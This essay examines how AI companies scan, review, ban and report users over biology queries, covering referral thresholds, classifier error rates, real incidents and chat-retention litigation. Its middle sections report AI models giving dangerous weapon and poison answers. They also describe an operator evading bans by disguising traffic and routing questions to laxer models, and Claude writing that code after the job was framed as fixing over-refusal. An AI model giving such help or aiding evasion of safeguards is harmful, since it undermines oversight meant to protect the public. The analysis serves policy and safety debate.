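# Should AI providers review and report users' biology queries to catch people seeking bioweapons?

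## What do AI providers do when a user seems to want a biological weapon?

The companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, scan what their users type, partly to find people who want help with a biological weapon. A biological weapon is a germ or toxin prepared to hurt people. When the scanning software flags a chat, the company can withhold the answer, have an employee read the conversation, ban the user or tell the police. A withheld answer is an annoyance, but a police visit can upend the user's life, so the grounds for withholding an answer may not be enough to justify calling the police.

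The question became pressing once models became useful in laboratory work. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, describes how a chatbot explained to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, how to plan a massacre. An AI company had hired Relman to test the chatbot before release, and the exchange took place in the summer of 2025. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* mentions a study in which ChatGPT did better than most expert virologists on hard questions about laboratory protocols. Both findings concern the quality of chatbots' answers and don't show that a user could make a weapon. Some scientists say that making a working virus still takes specialised knowledge, equipment and a lot of practice at the bench.

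The other reason is that the provider may be the only party that sees the request. Someone who buys laboratory supplies leaves a trace with the seller. Someone who asks a chatbot at the kitchen table leaves a trace with the company that runs it and, at that stage, probably nowhere else. (With an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, even the developer sees nothing.)

The provider's job is hard because some research is dual-use, meaning it can serve medicine or defence but can also help someone cause harm. A vaccine developer, a student preparing for an exam and a would-be attacker could all ask the same question about how a virus gets into a cell.

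### From refusal to referral

In June 2025, OpenAI gave its first full account of how it handles questions from users who seem to want a biological weapon. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a series of steps, which are easiest to understand by following one chat through them.

The first obstacle is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse requests that are openly about weapons. For dual-use topics such as virology or genetic engineering, the model gives the general public an overview that an expert could use, but leaves out the step-by-step detail and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need. In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. According to *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, by Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit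 that works on nuclear and biological risks, OpenAI sorted biological content for this version by colour. The system blocks red content, which has no legitimate purpose. It usually gives a general answer on yellow content, which could be dangerous but has scientific uses. It can share most green content, which is basic science.

Users sometimes get around a model's refusals, so providers also run a biology classifier, a separate program that reads prompts and answers and flags or blocks those that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI runs such classifiers continuously on every product that uses its most advanced models. If the classifier rates an answer as unsafe, the answer is blocked before the user sees it.

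The block also triggers a review. More software reads the exchange first, and OpenAI brings in a person "when needed", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. The best source on what that person does is OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), but it is about violence and does not mention biology, so the process for biology may differ. Trained reviewers, who work under confidentiality rules and have limited access to user information, read the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for closer review, or conclude that the user broke the rules or may be about to hurt someone.

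Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the answers. A classifier can still stop a dangerous reply as it is being written, but a reviewer cannot read the chat later unless the contract lets the provider keep flagged material.

After review, providers move to account-level enforcement, which means warning, investigating or banning the user rather than acting on a single message. OpenAI wrote that biological misuse can lead to suspension and that it may investigate the user further. It was more specific about violence, saying that it disables the account, bans the same person's other accounts, tries to stop them from opening new ones, and lets them appeal.

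The last step is referral, in which a provider itself decides to pass a user's details or chats to police or another authority. OpenAI (2026) has a separate policy for requests from police, under which it hands over user data in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency that it believes in good faith to involve "a danger of death or serious physical injury". OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for chats and other user content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. It also lists 126,597 child safety reports that OpenAI made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It gives no count of referrals over violence or biology, so an outsider cannot learn how many users reach this last step.

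Anthropic appears to follow much the same order, though less of it is in writing. ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company said it had stopped people from using Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for calling the police is harder to find. Brinsa (2026), a consultant and commentator, complained in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company's policies state what it may do but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. Brinsa was writing about threats of violence, but a user with a biology question would want to know the same things.

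### Why patterns matter more than single messages

Teran reports that when OpenAI mapped out how a person might misuse its models in biology, it concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions. It therefore focused on detecting prolonged misuse and on the stages where AI help would be most dangerous, and gave up trying to block every question that might conceivably do harm.

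Reviewing a user's messages together has two advantages. First, each question in a long project may look like coursework, but the order of the questions, the user's persistence and a drift towards practical detail give a reviewer more evidence. A single alarming question followed by three weeks of holiday planning, by contrast, is probably curiosity. Second, a long project gives the monitor many chances to catch it. To use invented numbers, a classifier that independently missed each worrying message half the time would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand times.

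That figure is too optimistic because the ten misses are not independent. A user who finds a wording that gets past the filter will keep using it. The pattern is also lost if the user spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' chatbots, because no single reviewer sees them all. Looking for patterns over weeks also requires someone to keep the chats for that long and link them to a person, which is more intrusive than checking each message and discarding it.

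### "Egregious" cases and "imminent" risks

OpenAI has published two different thresholds for notifying the police. In the June 2025 post on biology, it wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement in "egregious cases". In an April 2026 statement on violence, it said that it does notify them when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

The second wording is firmer because it omits "may". It also depends on how near and how likely the harm is ("imminent and credible") rather than how bad the user's conduct is ("egregious"). The April post lists weapons development among the things OpenAI's rules can forbid, but it doesn't withdraw the biology wording or state which test would apply to someone trying to make a bioweapon.

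The choice of standard matters a great deal, because "imminent" is a poor test for a weapon that takes months to develop. Suppose someone starts a project in March that could not hurt anybody before the autumn. The risk may be credible in March, but nobody would ordinarily call it imminent. By the time it is imminent, the person may have stopped asking questions, either because they already have the answers or because the provider closed their account in April. A company that applied "imminent" literally would hardly ever refer a biology case early enough for the referral to help.

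OpenAI has loosened the test somewhat. Its criteria now allow for the possibility that a user may not state the target, means or timing of an attack. This helps with a person who is close to acting but doesn't say so. It helps less when everyone agrees that any harm would be months away.

If the danger is months off, the provider has time to gather more evidence before it reports someone who may be a graduate student with a legitimate reason for asking. But this only works if the provider can still see what the user asks, and it can't after a ban. The user can open another account under a different name, go to a competitor or download an open-weight model, and the company that knew about the earlier questions no longer sees the later ones. For weapons that take months to develop, a ban without a referral to the police makes sense if the company has concluded that the user was no real danger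 or that the ban alone will end the project. It makes much less sense if the company was unsure.

"Egregious" avoids the problem of timing, but it is also vague. OpenAI does not explain in the post whether the word refers to how dangerous the information was or to how clearly the user meant harm. A reckless hobbyist might seek very dangerous information without clearly meaning harm.

### Hundreds of accounts and no referral

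A Wall Street Journal investigation of 25 July 2026 gives some idea of how OpenAI applied these rules. According to Pearl's summary, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), current and former employees of AI companies, and outside advisers and researchers, told the newspaper that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. Some got detailed answers that a high-school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. No American federal law required it to, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

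OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. It said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and tests them before release, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It also said that it reports such cases to law enforcement when it judges them to be credible real-world dangers. By that account, the company reviewed these users and found none who met that standard.

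Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI judged rightly, because nobody has established what the users wanted. Pearl reads the Journal as strongly implying that they were ordinary members of the public and not testers, but such people may be morbidly curious, writing a thriller, or trying to find out what the chatbot will allow. CybersecAsia notes that it is also unclear whether the people behind similar prompts at other AI companies meant harm or were stress-testing the systems. So it would be wrong to say that OpenAI let hundreds of terrorists go. The share of queries about poison also matters, because "imminent" is a more sensible test for a poisoning than for an engineered disease. A poisoning is closer to ordinary murder, with fewer victims and less preparation.

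The investigation found that some dangerous answers reached users in the summer of 2025, even though OpenAI had announced that June that its monitors were always on and would block unsafe answers. Refusal and blocking failed in those cases, but detection and banning worked, at least for the known accounts. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because they feared hindering health researchers. That fear is reasonable, but the less a company's models refuse, the more it depends on the people and programs that review chats afterwards.

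### When the user threatens violence

AI companies have reported users to the police. Anthropic made two such referrals within about six weeks in 2026, both of which Brinsa recounts from news reports. In one case, on a Friday in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police on the following Tuesday morning. The man told a local news site that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

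In the second case, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a human team read them. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) cites local reporting that the company decided the threat was credible and informed the police. Deputies arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge for making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she said she had been using Claude as a diary.

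In both cases the user explicitly named a target and a weapon. Both cases may still have been harmless, and the reviewers had no sure way to find out. In biology chats, users seldom reveal even that much. They ask technical questions, and the reviewer has to guess their purpose from the questions alone. A rule that requires an open threat will work acceptably well for shootings but miss most of what a careful person would type while trying to make a biological weapon.

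The case that has done most to change the practice is one in which OpenAI decided not to refer a user to the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that software had detected the account and that human reviewers had then decided she had broken the rules, but had not referred her because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

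About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers declined. So OpenAI was already using imminence as its test for violence in June 2025, the same month it wrote of "egregious cases" in biology. The two wordings look more like separate rules in use at the same time than an old rule and its replacement.

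CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, notes that she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban. O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI found a second account only after her name became public. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

British Columbia thinks a referral could have stopped her. In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Whether that allegation is true depends on what the police would have done in the summer of 2025 with a report of violent scenarios in a chat. More of the facts may come out, though perhaps not soon. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported in October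 that the company was contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

OpenAI brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and policing to rework its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under its present rules. The letter also promises a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. These promises all concern violence, and the letter makes none about users whose questions are about biology.

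## Does reviewing biology queries catch the right people?

The best public evidence on what biology review finds is a threat report Anthropic released in September 2026. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support a biological weapon. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could harm them.

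### What Anthropic found

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that would affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property and can be used for good or harm. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic investigated because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

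The request led the investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero data retention service to hide what its users asked. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, they were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had set the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

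This is discouraging evidence about how well bans work. The investigation was more useful than the ban because it revealed a whole network to Anthropic and the authorities, which blocking a message alone would not have done.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic judged that the models had given mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It banned the account but doesn't explain what first drew its attention.

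The classifier did let through a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The applicant wanted to find out which genes help the virus disable its host's defences, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole document in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen it. Anthropic traced the account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Shared accounts like this make it harder for reviewers to find a pattern in one person's questions. Banning the account also cut off customers who may never have asked about a virus.

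The last two cases concern toxins. One researcher, who said they were looking for new painkillers and other medicines, built a catalogue of venom molecules and a program to optimise them. Some of the molecules acted on targets involved in paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the progress reports vague about which toxins they were. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts studying new compounds that might become drugs.

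Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve. A pharmacologist in Boston could have asked the same questions without breaking that rule. The users in all five cases had got around the regional restrictions, so the cases are better evidence that Anthropic can find scientists who hide their location than that it can find people who want a weapon.

In a wider search, Anthropic also started with who the users were and only then asked whether their biology research was worrying. It looked at 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

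Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot identify people seeking bioweapons on its own, because nobody can reliably judge a user's intent from highly technical questions. It also wants information about accounts and institutions, stored chats, and trusted access for vetted scientists. Even scientists may not know what their work is for, and Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

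The press did not always report this uncertainty. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate and had chosen to err on the side of caution. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated as fact that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which is more than Anthropic claimed. If Anthropic had named the scientists, they would have been publicly accused because of a suspicion the company could not resolve.

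### How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic has published error rates for its classifiers, which cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. A program called a probe, which uses very little computing power, monitors Claude's internal activity while the model writes its answer. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier checks the question and answer together and helps decide whether to block the exchange.

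Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system for scanning every chat. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. The previous version refused 0.38% of harmless queries. Scanning is also no longer expensive, since the new system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the previous version.

Detection is harder to measure. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get weapons information past the new system, and found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. No tester found a method that worked on all eight. Outside testers may find more weaknesses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on the company's August risk assessment,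 thezvi (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new ways past the classifiers than Anthropic's other testing programmes.

All these people knew they were attacking a filter, and the organisers knew who they were. Nobody knows which of Claude's users are really seeking weapons, so nobody can work out what share of them the classifier catches.

The 0.05% figure is a share of all traffic, most of which is not about biology, so it may understate how often biology questions are wrongly flagged. If, hypothetically, 1% of exchanges concern biology and all the wrong flags fall among them, the classifier would wrongly flag 5% of biology exchanges. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) put 73 harmless science questions to Claude Opus 4.5, which blocked three about storing protein samples and growing bacteria.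 One researcher's 73 questions can't establish a rate for the general public, but they suggest that biologists get more than their share of refusals.

A company partly chooses how many harmless people its classifier stops. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it thought the model could give real help to someone making a weapon. People who asked about their own lab results could be switched to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut these switches by about 85%. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable Opus 5. Fable 5.1, which followed in September, keeps the same biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

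*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, measured how often Claude models refused to deal with sequences for toxins and with harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. Sonnet 5 therefore refused slightly more of the toxins but more than five times as many of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either. These refusals came from the models, so they don't show how accurate Anthropic's separate classifier is, but anyone who sets a classifier's threshold faces the same kind of trade-off between catching dangerous requests and blocking harmless ones.

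Some bans are also mistaken. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. Those numbers cover every kind of violation, and the company doesn't give a separate count for biology.

### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless people if hardly anyone is looking for a weapon. The share of users who are looking for one is called the base rate. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how strongly the base rate affects the proportion of flagged users who are harmless.

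Suppose that 1.2 million people ask a company's chatbot about biology in a week, and that ten of them seek a weapon. A classifier catches 99% of the seekers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It flags about ten seekers and 1,200 harmless users, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Human reviewers then read the flagged chats and keep 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about nine seekers and 24 harmless users, so 28% of the remaining flags are right. If only one user that week were a seeker, the reviewers would still be left with 24 harmless users, and about 4% of the remaining flags would be right.

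Doing the same calculation in odds makes it easier to see how much evidence is missing. Before any scanning, the odds that a given user seeks a weapon are 1 to 120,000. The classifier is 990 times as likely to flag a seeker as a harmless user, which shortens the odds to about 1 to 121. The reviewers are 47.5 times as likely to keep a true flag as a false one, which shortens them to about 1 to 2.6. To be 90% sure before calling the police, a company would need further evidence that is about 23 times as likely to come from a seeker as from a harmless user. A stated wish to kill people might be that strong, but one more technical question about viruses probably wouldn't be.

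How much the errors matter depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only blocks answers, it slightly inconveniences 1,200 out of 1.2 million people in a week. If its staff read the chats, those 1,200 people lose some privacy so that the company can find ten others. If it reports everyone who is left after review, the police will hear about 1,250 or so innocent people in a year. But a 28% chance that somebody is trying to make a biological weapon is very high, and even 4% would justify a closer look. The low hit rate is a good reason to gather more evidence before banning or reporting anyone, but not to ignore the flags.

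Nobody knows the true base rate, but known plots are rare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a database of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 of which led to its use. The count excludes cases with too little evidence of a real plot, such as those where investigators found only a laptop with information on dangerous pathogens. A reviewer reading a worrying biology chat often has about the same amount of evidence.

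An accident led Anthropic to carry out something like this exercise on real conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a wrongly applied setting disabled the biology classifiers for outside contractors who gave feedback on Claude. The error lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to play the attacker. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use.

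Anthropic could explain 95% of the flags because it knew who the contractors were and what work they were doing. A company that reviews chats from the general public doesn't have that information about its users. However, contractors are not typical users, and this kind of search can't show what Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

### Who gets past review

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without this review and reporting. Copying may also increase the number of models without safeguards. In its threat report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese laboratories of secretly training models on Claude's answers, and warns that such copies can pick up dangerous abilities, including in biology, without the safeguards.

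Users can also switch to a stricter or laxer company, as the operator in the chikungunya case did on behalf of dozens of scientists. Richter found large differences between providers. Google's Gemini gave fuller answers than Claude or ChatGPT and sometimes missed signs of harmful intent. Google also offers Gemini on its search page to people who haven't logged in, and in those cases it has no account to ban or report.

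Defenders of review can reply that it still makes a weapon harder to build. The bird-flu researcher got help, but from models that Anthropic considers incapable of expert-level biology. Someone who has to use a weaker model will probably make more mistakes and take longer, and an attacker who loses months may give up or attract attention in some other way. I would not rely too heavily on this argument, because it holds only while the models that nobody monitors remain well behind the best ones.

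Users who hide their purpose are harder to catch. Anthropic considers open malice a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated, and expects capable people to make their questions look like ordinary research. Reading many chats together helps here too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, which the company tested on self-harm and violence. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. That seems a sensible response to an uncertain flag, because a harmless user loses some answers but keeps the account.

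However, patterns take time to form, and thezvi doubts that an attacker always needs much time. Someone who has solved every problem but one might get what they need from a single conversation, and a reviewer would have almost nothing to compare it with.

Reviewers also need some training in virology to judge whether a plan to delete a gene would weaken a virus or reveal how to strengthen it. In the invented example, the reviewers wrongly kept 2% of the false flags. If they knew little biology and kept 20% to be safe, they would be left with 240 harmless users and the same nine seekers, and the share of kept flags that were correct would drop from 28% to about 4%.

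The best argument for review is that many dangerous people are careless. The woman in Florida who threatened a sheriff's office typed her threats into Claude, and someone who wants a poison may be no more discreet. The safeguards are also mainly meant to stop inexperienced people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added protections to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices who wanted biological weapons.

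In November 2025, police in India made an arrest in an alleged plot involving ricin, a poison from castor beans, and reportedly found ChatGPT searches afterwards. If the reports are right, at least one suspect put questions to a chatbot whose owner could have read them. But the case doesn't show that OpenAI's review caught anyone or that ChatGPT gave useful help. It also doesn't show that a reviewer would have recognised the danger, because before an arrest a suspect's questions about ricin look much like a crime novelist's.

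## What does review cost users in privacy?

A reviewer trying to tell a poisoner from a crime novelist has to read more of what each of them typed, which is possible only if the company kept it. People other than safety reviewers might also want to read those records.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some misuse can't be seen in a single chat. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who disguise threats as routine research.

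In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You? Part 2*, Christakis (2026) describes four ways a stored chat can leave the company: the provider refers it to the police, the government demands it, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains it, or somebody steals it. Christakis, a European lawyer writing mainly about American law, points out that the law treats a chat as an ordinary record, with much less protection than the same words would have if the user had said them to a doctor.

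### How long do the companies keep chats?

| Kind of chat | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in the user's history | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted by the user | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days |
| Flagged as breaking the rules | No fixed limit given | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the safety score |
| Sent through the API, the service for software developers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
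| Under a zero data retention contract | Not stored | Not stored, but the strongest models normally require 30 days' storage |

Both companies make exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing their rules. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows longer storage for "security or legal obligations" without setting a limit. It also lets OpenAI keep a temporary chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety.

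Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets limits on how long flagged chats are kept, and *How long do you store my organization's data?* repeats them for businesses. Under these limits, Anthropic can keep the score that its safety software gives a chat for five years after the chat itself is deleted. If the software wrongly flags a virologist in 2026, Anthropic could still hold the score in 2032, when nobody could reread the conversation to see whether the flag was fair.

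Anthropic doesn't promise to delete the record sooner if a reviewer finds that the flag was a mistake. Most biology flags are probably false, so most of the people whose biology chats are in this archive are probably harmless. Keeping even a dismissed flag for a while makes sense, because a question from March may look different once the same user asks another in June. It is harder to see why the score should be kept longer than the text.

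Zero data retention gives the most protection, but only businesses can get it. OpenAI offers it to approved API customers. Anthropic withdrew it for its most capable models in June 2026, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the 30-day rule now also covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without storage while Anthropic introduces a replacement system.

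### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The best-known dispute over stored chats is about copyright, not safety. In late 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission to build their AI systems. Other news organisations joined in, and the plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as possible evidence of how the chatbot had used their work.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order requiring OpenAI to keep, as potential evidence, "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. Three days later, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider the order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. When a user deleted a chat, it now disappeared from the screen, but OpenAI kept a copy. One user's angry post about this drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege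 as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* and said it rested on speculation. According to Lightcap, the order covered ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions and most API customers, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to keep.

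District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, had already called this reasoning unsupported. The inference only requires that some users behave this way, but the order also covered everybody who had deleted a chat about an illness or a divorce.

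The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save new chats as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them news sites. In October, Lightcap wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the saved data.

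By then the parties were also disputing which chat logs OpenAI had to hand over. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the publishers asked for 120 million in July 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed. It then proposed to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected the proposal in November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

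OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' infringement claims, and that the publishers conceded this. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million chats were directly relevant. Wang didn't change her mind, and Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026.

The judges had two main reasons. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), they accepted that chats without any of the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Presumably, judging how much ChatGPT competes with newspapers also requires looking at chats where it doesn't. Wang also thought users had enough protection because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI had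 de-identified it, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with it.

Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) replied that nobody had asked or notified the users, and doubted that anonymising the chats would keep them private. The doubt is reasonable, because a person who describes a rare illness, a small town and an employer, or a biologist who describes an unpublished experiment, may be easy to recognise without a name.

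Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, bringing the total to 108 million. The additional logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who spoke of "hiding and destroying evidence". Deleting chats promptly protects users, but a company's lawyers may prefer to keep everything because, as these allegations show, an opponent in court may call deletion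 destroying evidence.

In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide all or part of the dispute without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

None of these orders settled whether a company may review chats for safety or when the police may obtain them, and none established that de-identification works. Stein asked only whether Wang's rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", so he might have struck a different balance himself. The case matters for safety review because it shows that a court can make a company's stored chats evidence in a dispute that its users have never heard of. A company that keeps flagged biology chats for two years could be ordered to produce two years of them.

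### Police demands and theft

In a referral, the provider chooses whose messages to hand over, whereas the police make that choice when they demand a chat. EFF argued in December 2025 that the American constitution already requires the police to get a warrant for chat logs, as they would for letters or emails. It asked AI companies to fight bulk demands, warn users before complying and publish the number of demands they receive.

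EFF is particularly worried about "reverse" warrants, in which the police have no suspect and ask a company to search all its users for one. Police have already used them to find everyone who was near a certain place or typed a certain phrase into a search engine, although some courts have begun to rule such demands unconstitutional. Christakis expects similar demands for chatbot prompts. If somebody mailed ricin to a politician, the police might ask for every user who mentioned castor beans that month. The list would include gardeners, pharmacology students and people who had just watched a crime drama. A provider that had already flagged such chats could produce it quickly.

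So far OpenAI has reported few requests for the content of chats for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But a single reverse warrant, which counts as one request, could expose many people.

Stored chats can be stolen or leaked as well as obtained by warrant. Christakis lists earlier leaks of chatbot conversations through unsecured databases, sharing features and stolen passwords. A leak of flagged biology chats would be especially harmful because it would link real people to alarming questions and might also expose dangerous answers that had slipped past the filters.

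### Who reads the chats, and who stops asking?

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else. EFF's examples include questions about how to get abortion pills and how to escape an abusive relationship. A biology question can be just as personal if the person asking has an infection or works in a lab that has had an accident.

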